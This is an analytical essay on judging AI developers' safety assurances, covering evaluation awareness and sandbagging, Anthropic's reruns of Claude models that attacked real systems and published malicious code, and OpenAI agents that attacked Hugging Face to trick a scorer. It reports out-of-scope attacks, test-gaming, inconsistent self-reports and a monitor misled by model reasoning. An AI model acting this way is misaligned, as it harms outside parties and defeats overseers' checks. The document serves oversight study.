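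The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did so with AI help (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. People with AI help did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and tended to get further through the other procedures. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

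The main result therefore supports "no significant uplift" but not "no uplift", because the interval runs from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling. The trial was also too small for the success rates it produced. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12.4%.

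The lack of a significant result is only weak evidence that AI help has no effect. If AI help doubled the odds, a trial like this would still find no significant effect 64% of the time. If AI help did nothing, the trial would find no significant effect about 95% of the time, assuming the usual 5% rate of false alarms. The likelihood ratio in favour of no effect is therefore 95/64, or about 1.5. By Bayes' rule, an observer who thought these two possibilities equally likely would raise the probability of no effect from 50% to about 60%. The pooled estimate is more informative, and makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely.

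A developer could fairly cite the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but not as evidence that its current model gives no help or that an experienced biologist would gain nothing. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Many participants made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. But the work was also easier than in a real attempt, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and split the project into separate tasks.

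### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asking which was which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese developers' models rose within months from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level.

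A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. When the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer that counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

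A model's ability to recognise tests matters for an assurance if it changes the results, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In June 2026, Anthropic described "only modest behavioral effects" so far. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported results from a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results come from one task, and peralice called them very tentative.

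Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings. All six did so less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. OpenAI's researchers cautioned that they had matched the tests and real cases only approximately.

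These experiments measure conduct. For a capability assurance, the main worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. In its September card, Anthropic reported that monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use had found no sandbagging. It also reported that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Test scores can also be too high. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Opus 4.6 identified the web-research test it was taking, then found and used the answer key, so its score overstated its research skill.

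Developers now publish more about how often models recognise tests than about how this affects their behaviour. Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. Without such an estimate, readers know the results may be wrong but cannot correct for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

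### Whether tests can establish that an ability is absent

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that even good behavioural tests cannot verify some safety claims. A model that hides a property throughout its tests leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so more tests of this kind cannot tell the two apart. Seth and Sankarapu apply this argument to claims that a model has no hidden objectives and to claims that its capacity for catastrophe is limited. They accept that behavioural tests can prove that an ability is present and are often adequate for narrow, moderate-risk claims about its limits.

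Seth and Sankarapu want developers to give outside testers evidence from inside the model as well. One method is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But such methods need access that independent testers rarely have. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that research on models' internal workings is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

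A model's failure on tests cannot prove that it lacks an ability, but it can still be evidence of the ability's absence. Suppose a set of tests would reveal an ability 90% of the time if the model did its best, and a model without the ability always fails. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of absence. If there is a 20% chance that a model with the ability would hide it, the tests would miss the ability 28% of the time and the ratio would drop to about 3.6. Only if such a model were certain to hide the ability would the ratio fall to 1 and the tests provide no evidence. The weight a capability assurance deserves therefore depends partly on the chance of concealment, and so on what the model intends.

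### Questions to put to a capability assurance

An observer can look for answers to the following questions in the system card or ask the developer. A missing answer is a reason to give the assurance less weight, but it is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

| Question | An answer that would support the assurance |
|---|---|
| Why these tasks? | A reason to expect that any model able to cause the harm would pass them |
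| How hard did the testers try to make the model succeed? | The tools, time and attempts they allowed, and the best score anyone else has obtained |
| What score would have changed the conclusion? | A pass mark that the developer fixed before testing, with a reason for it |
| How many separate tasks and attempts were there? | Enough to put the 3/*n* bound below the rate that would matter in real use |
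| How large an effect could the study have missed? | An interval that excludes a dangerous effect |
| Did the model recognise the tests? | A measurement of how recognition changed the results, as well as how often it occurred |
| Which step is the developer least sure of? | A named weakness, and an estimate of how it affects confidence in the conclusion |

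## Ask whether anyone could know what the model intends

After an accident, developers often say that their model did not intend to hurt anyone. Before asking for evidence, an observer needs to know what the developer means by "intend."

### What "intend" can mean

A developer who says a model did not intend harm may be talking about its goals. A goal in this sense is whatever best explains the model's behaviour across many situations. If a model keeps changing its methods in whatever way raises its test score, it is reasonable to say it has the goal of scoring well. Anthropic made a claim of this kind in its February 2026 *Risk Report*, under a heading that begins "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals".

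The developer may instead be talking about the reason a model gave. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Anyone with the transcript can check what the model wrote, but it is much harder to check whether the model would have done the same thing without that reason.

Sometimes a statement about a model's intention is only a metaphor for a fault in the test. "The model was just trying to finish the exercise" can mean that someone left a network connection open. That is a claim about the developer's equipment and staff, and engineers can confirm it without knowing anything about the model's aims.

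| What "intend" refers to | "It did not mean harm" is true if | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that explains behaviour across situations | Causing harm is not among the aims that best predict what the model does | The model keeps doing damage when damage no longer helps with its task |
| A reason in the model's written reasoning | The model wrote down no harmful purpose for the act | A passage in which it did |
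| A fault in the test set-up | The harm came from the fault, and a sound set-up would have prevented it | The same harm in a test without the fault |

"It did not mean harm" can be true in all of these senses and still give little comfort. A model may have no wish to damage anything and yet give the damage so little weight that it carries on, as a reckless driver does. A fault in the test does not rule out a fault in the model, because an accident may need both an open connection and a model that will use it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed its accidents to both a failure of operational security and problems with its models' behaviour.

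### Anthropic's assessment of 9 September

Those accidents happened during hacking exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden data. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. In July 2026 Anthropic called the cases closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In its assessment of 9 September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

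The September assessment reported two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious code in a public software repository, where fifteen outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated, so someone who read only the transcript could conclude that it had made an honest mistake.

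To test this, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether it was real.

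The model could therefore recognise the signs, but this comparison does not prove that it was dishonest. Unlike the copies, it had read instructions saying that there was no internet access, and a person who had read them would also have good reason not to take a single odd sign as proof. It is harder to excuse still believing the instructions after hundreds of such signs, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

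### Reruns with one circumstance changed

An experiment can distinguish between explanations that fit the same transcript. Anthropic cut the transcripts at chosen points, edited a detail, and let Mythos 5 continue from there many times. If the model attacked because it believed the target was simulated, clearer signs that the target was real should have made it attack less often.

The added signs changed what the model wrote but did not clearly change what it did. When the model was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns with the added signs, up from about 11% without them. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns either way. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real repository or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

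Anthropic then added a line stating that the machine was on the public internet. In these reruns the model never went ahead with its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

A model that attacks by honest mistake should become less likely to attack as its doubts grow. A model that wants to damage real companies should carry on even when it is certain they are real. Mythos 5 carried on while it had doubts and stopped once it was certain, as one would expect of a reckless model. Malice is still possible, since a malicious model might have stopped because so blunt a message suggested that someone was watching. But Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence of its actions, which counts against that explanation.

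Some of the behaviour may have had less to do with any goal than with a tendency to continue what the model was already doing. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% if the same reminder came three turns earlier.

The same method produced a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which broke into a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In the unedited reruns, it interacted with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed this rate, but a banner forbidding access reduced it to about 23%, and nearly all of those runs involved only reading. A direct note from the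 operator reduced it to zero. So Opus 4.7's stated reason, that it thought it had permission, helps explain what it did.

A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, broke into an unrelated company's system, recognised the company's name and stopped. This may have been luck rather than a sign of good intentions, because when Anthropic reran the model from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when the instructions in another rerun offered a way to give up without penalty, the model always did so soon after its original target went offline, which would be surprising if it had wanted to attack someone.

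Not everyone favours recklessness as the explanation. In CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described a fourth model as "fundamentally confused about what is happening". The model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tried to quit its exercise eight times before and during its attack on an outside system, but the quit command did not work. Those attempts make a desire to do harm unlikely. Anthropic has not studied this case in the same depth, and without reruns the transcript fits both confusion and recklessness, because a confused model that never checks whose system it has entered could be described either way.

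Reruns also have weaknesses. Anthropic often used another Claude model to simulate the responses of outside systems, and when a rerun starts halfway through an attack, the model may continue only because the earlier steps are already in its context. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the results and could not check them all by hand. It places more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage. This is sensible because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will often distort both conditions in a similar way.

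A claim about goals also needs evidence from other situations. Anthropic built new exercises in which the only solution was out of bounds, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have had a lasting tendency, not just bad luck in one test. But in every harmful run, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. The exercises therefore can't show how often any of the models would take such actions against a company it believed was real.

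### Signs inside the model

Researchers can also check whether what a model writes matches what its internal activity represents. Anthropic used one tool that turns patterns of internal activity into short plain-language descriptions, and another that measures how closely a pattern resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word.

During the incident, Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the descriptions of its internal activity contained a signal that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the nearby text expressed doubt. The other tool found patterns linked to words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

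These differences are suggestive, but the tools are hard to interpret. The written descriptions from one of them can include made-up details. That tool described some of the model's later answers as "building a justification for continuing", which might reveal a hidden motive or might just summarise an answer that argued for continuing. Anthropic called the results inconclusive on their own. They are some evidence because they agree with the reruns, but they would not support a public statement about what Mythos 5 really believed.

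Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Those are also the methods that rely on the model to report its reasons honestly. The company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, and about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief.

### METR's finding on OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a similar set of tests in July. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI's early account was that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a benchmark. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research then held an inquiry. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded instead that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring software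 worked so that they could trick it.

Part of the evidence is what the agents wrote. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the report that the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer. Other agents wrote that they wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure the group could share.

The agents' behaviour gives the finding firmer support. Within hours of making contact with one another, they worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task in the test, so they had little need to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained an answer improperly. They were apparently wrong, but the belief explains why they valued information about the scorer more than another copy of the answers.

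This explanation would have been less plausible if the agents had mostly collected answers and then left, which theft would have explained better, or if they had kept taking data irrelevant to the score, which would have suggested some further aim. Activity at Hugging Face did fall after the attack produced little that helped trick the scorer, but many agents' runs ended at about the same time, so the fall is only weak support for the explanation.

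Widespread attempts to mislead people would have suggested that the agents were trying to escape human control. The agents researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, their reasoning about this always concerned the automated scorer. A separate search found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although one disguised a malicious software change with a misleading description.

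The best test would be a rerun in which the agents already know exactly how the scorer works. If they attacked anyway, the finding would be in doubt. The investigators could not run this test because they had no access to the internal OpenAI model behind most of the activity. Their conclusion therefore rests on transcripts and messages, without the kind of experiment that changed Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.

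They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read those transcripts. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they had not noticed the model lying but were "not confident" that they would have detected any lies.

A project can also have a purpose that many of its members don't share. Of 533 agents active on the agents' message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, these agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they thought the research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Agents with that inclination might also have joined an attack with a different purpose. How readily such agents follow one another may be more useful for predicting what they will do next than why the attack began.

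The finding partly supports OpenAI's assurance that the attack was a byproduct of the models "attempting to solve" the test, since the agents' aims do seem to have centred on the test. But "solve" is too favourable a description, because many of the agents were confident that their task was impossible and were looking for a way to cheat.

### What a model's own denial adds

If a reporter asks a chatbot whether it, or another version of it, meant any harm, the answer is usually very weak evidence. If the developer trained the model to describe itself as harmless, the model may do so whether or not the description is accurate, and its denial is then not independent confirmation of what the developer says. A chatbot in ordinary use also has no record of an incident unless someone supplies the transcript, so without one it can only guess or repeat what it has read.

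As an invented example, suppose an observer has heard the developer's assurance and thinks there is a 75% chance (odds of 3 to 1) that the model had no harmful aim. Suppose also that the model would deny having a harmful aim in 98% of cases where it had none and in 95% of cases where it had one. The likelihood ratio is 98/95, about 1.03, so the model's denial raises the probability only from 75% to about 76%.

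An admission would be much stronger evidence. On the same figures, the model would admit to a harmful aim in 2% of innocent cases and 5% of guilty ones. An admission would therefore be 2.5 times as likely if the model were guilty, and it would lower the probability of innocence from 75% to about 55%.

However, a leading question can produce an admission. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to enter the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company, it conceded every time that it did not have permission. It may have realised its mistake, or it may have followed the hint in the question. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also readily admitted to bias in the transcripts of the earlier incidents, which Anthropic found reassuring, but they were mostly commenting on other models' actions. It is easier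 to be candid about someone else's conduct, and a developer can train a model to sound candid.

A model's account of its actions can even make a dangerous act harder to detect. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

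Defenders of self-reports can reply that the same assessment relies on them throughout. A model's statement is weak evidence on its own, but researchers can use it to make a prediction and check it. Opus 4.7 claimed to have permission, and it mostly stopped when Anthropic made clear that it had none. Mythos 5 claimed that its target was simulated, but it kept attacking at the same rate when it wrote that the target might be real. Only Opus 4.7's explanation passed the test, though both may have sounded equally sincere.

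Inconsistent answers are also informative. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases the model withdrew the concession and insisted that there was no risk, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. When it withdrew the concession, its two answers contradicted each other, so at least one could not have been an honest report of what it believed. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question promised that no operator would read the reply (27%, up from 13%). The promise had no bearing on whether the target was real, so an honest report should not have depended on it.

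A developer, or an outsider with access to the model and its transcripts, can do this kind of checking, and a member of the public can ask for the result. To be useful, "it did not mean harm" has to be a claim about what the model would have done in different circumstances, such as "it would have stopped if it had known that it lacked permission". There is good evidence that this was broadly true of Opus 4.7. But in reruns of key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. A customer who accepts that the model meant no harm should also know that it might break into a real company's system unless someone tells it not to.

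## Work out what repetition adds

Ten repetitions of the same assurance may be much less than ten pieces of evidence. The developer may have run ten tests, or run one test and announced the result ten times. Even ten separate tests are weaker evidence than they seem if the same developer runs and reports them all.

### A model of repeated assurances

Suppose a developer is either honest or strategic, and an observer assigns probability *r* to its being honest. A strategic developer gives the assurance every time, whether or not the claim is true. An honest developer runs a fresh test before each statement and stops making the claim once a test shows it is false. Each test has a probability *d* of exposing a false claim and never rejects a true one.

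A false claim can therefore survive *n* assurances in two ways. The developer may be strategic, which has probability 1 − *r*, or it may be honest and have missed the problem in all *n* tests, which has probability *r*(1 − *d*)ⁿ. A true claim always survives. Dividing the probability of *n* assurances if the claim is true by their probability if it is false gives:

likelihood ratio = 1 / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *d*)ⁿ]

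In this invented example, *r* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.3. The table gives the likelihood ratio and, in brackets, the probability that an observer who started at 50% would then assign to the claim being true.

| Number of assurances | A fresh test before each one | All based on one test | If they came from independent witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 (55%) | 1.22 (55%) | 1.22 (55%) |
| 5 | 2.0 (67%) | 1.22 (55%) | 2.7 (73%) |
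| 10 | 2.4 (71%) | 1.22 (55%) | 7.3 (88%) |

The last column is 1.22 raised to the power of the number of assurances. This is wrong for one developer, because a developer that was strategic the first time is still strategic the tenth time. The calculation assumes ten unrelated speakers, each with a separate chance of being honest.

However many fresh tests the developer runs, the likelihood ratio never rises above 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2.5 here. With 1,000 such cases, half of them with true claims, developers would still be making all 500 true claims after ten assurances. Honest developers would have dropped all but about 8 of their 300 false claims because of their tests, but strategic developers would still be making all 200 of theirs. Almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the developer is honest, and more tests by the same developer cannot remove it.

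The limit rises quickly with trust, reaching 10 if *r* is 0.9, so it matters how well the developer's earlier statements support a high value of *r*. Better tests help the observer get close to the limit sooner. With *r* at 0.6, a single test that catches 90% of false claims gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, which is higher than six of the weaker tests give together.

The formula also assumes that each new test has a fresh chance of finding the problem. If there is a 20% chance that the developer's methods could never expose a given false claim, perhaps because the model hides the ability whenever it recognises a test, the limit falls from 2.5 to about 1.9.

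Real companies aren't simply honest or strategic. If a company's honesty varied at random from one statement to the next, repetition would add more evidence than the formula gives, and the independent-witness column would be more accurate. But a company's reasons for distorting the truth, such as a coming release or a lawsuit, usually last for more than one statement.

### What counts as new evidence

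When a developer repeats a claim, an observer should ask what has happened since the last time. For example, OpenAI's spokesperson told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. That statement added no evidence beyond the system card unless OpenAI had run another test in the meantime.

News coverage can make one statement look like many. If twenty outlets quote the same statement from a spokesperson, the observer still has one assurance. An article adds evidence if its reporter learned something independently, for example by reading the test logs or interviewing an engineer who ran the test.

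Assurances about different models can also depend on each other. For example, Anthropic based its assurance about Claude Sonnet 5 on its earlier judgement that Claude Mythos 5 was below the same threshold. An observer who counted the two as separate findings would count that judgement twice.

Repeating a claim adds more evidence when outsiders have had a new chance to prove it false. Suppose that, between one assurance and the next, outside researchers have a 10% chance of discovering and publishing the error in a false claim. The claim would then have only about a 35% chance of surviving ten such intervals. Dividing the ratio of 2.4 by 0.35 gives about 6.9, which raises the observer's confidence in the claim from 50% to 87%. Even these fairly weak outside checks push the ratio well above 2.5, because they can expose a false claim whether the developer is strategic or honest. But the calculation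 applies only if outsiders have access to the model or its logs. Without that access, the lack of a refutation is very weak evidence.

A developer can also add evidence by repeating a claim in a setting where false statements carry a new penalty, such as testimony under oath, because some strategic developers would refuse to repeat the claim there.

### "Not yet" about a stronger model

When a developer says that its latest model has "not yet" reached a dangerous level, it is making a new claim about a new model, even though the claim may sound like a repeat of an earlier assurance. If the new model is more capable than the last, the new claim is also less likely to be true than the earlier one was, before the observer hears any assurance.

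Suppose a developer releases four models, each stronger than the one before, and gives the same assurance about each after one fresh test. The likelihood ratio stays at 1.22, but the invented starting probabilities fall from one model to the next.

| Model | Probability that it is below the threshold, before the assurance | After the assurance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 96% |
| Second | 85% | 87% |
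| Third | 65% | 69% |
| Fourth | 40% | 45% |

The developer has used the same words four times, but the observer should think the fourth statement is probably false. The assurance may also be weaker evidence for later models, because stronger models can saturate a developer's tests. If the chance of detecting a false claim fell from 30% to 10%, the fourth assurance would raise the probability that the claim is true only from 40% to about 41%.

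A developer that says each new model is below a danger threshold will be right until one crosses it. Its earlier correct assurances may be evidence of its honesty, but they are poor evidence that the next model is safe. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity less than two months after rating GPT-5.6 below that level. An observer who had grown more confident with each earlier rating would have been most confident just before the change.

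A better basis for the starting probability is how much the new model has improved on related tests and how close the previous one came to the threshold. New models aren't always stronger, so the starting probability may be higher for a smaller, cheaper model than for the flagship before it.

### When a standing phrase disappears

If a developer has put the same sentence in every system card for two years, readers expect it in the next one and learn little from seeing it again. They can learn a lot if the developer leaves it out.

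Using the same invented numbers, suppose there is also a 2% chance that the developer drops a sentence for an innocent reason, such as a shorter format. A sentence that is still true would disappear only for such a reason. If it has become false, there is also an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) that the developer is honest and its latest test reveals the problem. The false sentence therefore has about a 20% chance of disappearing, roughly ten times that of the true one. An observer who thought the sentence equally likely to be true or false should lower the probability that it is true from 50% to about 9% if it disappears, but raise it only to 55% if it stays.

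This inference is strong only if the developer rarely drops sentences for innocent reasons. If the chance of an innocent deletion were 10%, the sentence's disappearance would lower the probability only to about 28%. A phrase that the developer has kept through several changes of format therefore deserves more attention than one that has appeared twice.

OpenAI replaced its usual sentence about cybersecurity with a new one in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, so readers did not have to guess what the change meant. When a developer drops a sentence without replacing it, the observer should check whether the sentence has moved to another document and whether the developer has retired the test behind it or redefined the threshold.

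Some innocent explanations are easy to check. For example, Anthropic said that its narrowed promise of risk reports restored the wording of the original commitment, and anyone could compare the two. An observer can also ask the developer whether the old sentence still holds. If the developer won't repeat a statement it used to publish unprompted, a change of format becomes a less likely explanation.

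In this model, only an honest developer drops a sentence because it has become false. A strategic developer keeps it, especially if it expects readers to compare editions. The deletion therefore suggests both that the assurance no longer holds for the AI model and that the developer is honest.

### How people respond to repetition

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even when they have no new reason to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate how true those statements and some new ones are. Having read a statement earlier is no evidence that it is true (the likelihood ratio is 1), so it should not affect the ratings.

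Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average repeated statement would seem truer than about 64% of new ones. The effect was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17 standard deviations. Results varied a lot between studies, so these averages are only a rough guide to how any one reader would react to a company's statement.

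More repetition can strengthen the effect. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions, but the gains became smaller after about nine.

Judging a claim's truth on first hearing it seems to reduce the effect of repetition. In studies where participants did this, Ye and colleagues found a repetition effect of only 0.10, with an interval that included zero. But the protection may fade after about two days, and general warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. An observer could write down a probability and the reasons for it when an assurance first appears, then change the figure only when new evidence arrives. The studies didn't test this exact habit, but it would at least prevent a sense of familiarity from replacing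 the original judgement.

People also often fail to notice when several reports depend on one source. Pillai and Fazio's *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* reports three experiments with 718 people. The experiments varied whether headlines were repeated in the same words or different ones, and whether one social media user or several shared them. Repetition increased belief by a similar amount in every case.

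In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) studied news articles that share a source. They had three groups, 240 people in all, read invented articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four favourable articles, each citing a different expert, and one unfavourable article. A second group read the same articles, except that all four favourable ones cited the same expert. The third group read only one article on each side.

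Compared with the third group, people who saw four different experts were 15 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, that the economy would improve. People who saw one expert cited four times were 13 points more confident. The 2-point gap was not statistically significant, even though most participants could identify the experts they had read about.

This might have been reasonable if readers assumed that four journalists had independently chosen the best expert. So Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with essays supposedly written by students, who could not have checked the claims themselves, and got nearly the same result. In another version, half the participants said beforehand that articles citing different sources would be more believable. Their confidence rose by 20 points after reading articles that cited four different experts, and by 14 points when the articles all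 cited the same one. That difference was not significant either, but the group was small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect.

People did much better when the claim was about something a witness had directly seen. In articles about a bear on a school campus, four separate witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but one witness cited four times raised it by only 4, which was not a significant increase. Readers of AI news may find it harder to notice that reports share a source, because a claim that a model is below a threshold combines a test result with expert judgement. Asking who saw the test can help.

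Later work suggests that most people miss this dependence, but that some notice it with enough repetition. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), Alister and colleagues gave 78 American adults social media posts about 60 real-world claims, and found that whether a consensus was independent made little difference to most of them. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten posts supporting genetically modified crops. After four posts, one repeated expert and several different experts had raised confidence by similar amounts. Between four and ten posts, confidence levelled off for the repeated expert but kept rising for the different ones. A second experiment, with posts opposing the crops, had the same result. These results are closer to what the formula recommends, but both experiments concerned a single topic on which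 most people had no strong opinion.

Repetition also makes an opinion seem more popular. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) gave 177 students comments from an invented discussion among New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land. Students who read one comment in favour estimated that 57% of the state's homeowners agreed. The estimate rose to 66% when the same person made three such comments, and to 72% when three people made one each. Repetition by one person therefore raised the estimate about 60% as much as comments from three people did.

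Weaver and colleagues report that, across their studies, one person repeating an opinion had on average 90% of the influence of three people. That figure appears to compare total ratings, which include the effect a single statement would have had anyway. But in their smaller experiment, with 60 students, one employee's repeated opinion did have about as much effect as the opinions of three employees.

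Another of their experiments is closer to a press statement that many outlets copy. Participants read an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party, and half of them saw the same text three times, as if through a software quirk. Those who saw it once estimated that 38% of the party agreed with the writer, while those who saw it three times estimated 44%. The effect remained when the researchers counted only people who knew they had read copies of one person's message.

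Prior knowledge protected people only temporarily. Princeton students read repeated comments on a campus issue where they already knew the general opinion. The repetition didn't significantly affect their estimates of support for the opinion at first, but it did after they had spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article. These experiments measured how widespread people thought an opinion was, not whether they thought it was true. They are most relevant when a reader has the impression that "everyone says" a model is safe but can't remember that everyone was quoting its developer.

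### Whether frequent denial is suspicious

Some people instead grow suspicious of a company that keeps denying something. Connor Desai and colleagues cite research by Koch and Zerback, who suggested that excessive repetition can cause distrust because it looks like an attempt to persuade. But that research concerned how audiences react, and their distrust can be mistaken.

How many denials a developer issues depends heavily on how often people ask. Suppose reporters ask a developer twice in May whether its models could escape from a test, and twenty times in July, after a rival's model has done so. If the developer says no every time, it will issue ten times as many denials in July even though nothing about its own models has changed.

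Reporters may be questioning a developer because employees have leaked worrying test results. In that case, the leak is evidence against the developer's assurance, but an observer who has already taken it into account should not count the resulting denials as further evidence of danger.

Unprompted denials could be more revealing. If a developer would volunteer a denial in 30% of cases where it had something to hide and 20% of cases where it did not, a volunteered denial would lower the probability that the denial is true from 50% to 40%. This wouldn't apply to an assurance in a system card that the developer publishes with every model, since the release schedule explains why the assurance appeared.

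The suspicion is still partly justified, because an unbroken series of assurances can reduce trust in the developer while increasing belief in the claim. In the 1,000 imaginary cases, 60% of the developers were honest at the start. After ten assurances, about 708 developers are still making their claims, and only about 308, or 44%, are honest. Most of the honest developers with false claims have found the problem and stopped, while every strategic developer has continued. Meanwhile, the probability that the claim is true has risen from 50% to 71%.

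Trust falls much less if the claim was likely to be true from the start. If the observer had begun 95% sure of it, the probability that the developer is honest would fall only from 60% to 59%, because an honest developer would probably have made the same claim.

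## Compare what the developer gains with what a false statement costs

Repeating an assurance cannot remove doubt about the developer's honesty. An observer can learn something about whether the developer is honest by comparing what it gains if people believe the assurance with what it loses if the assurance proves false.

### What a costless statement can convey

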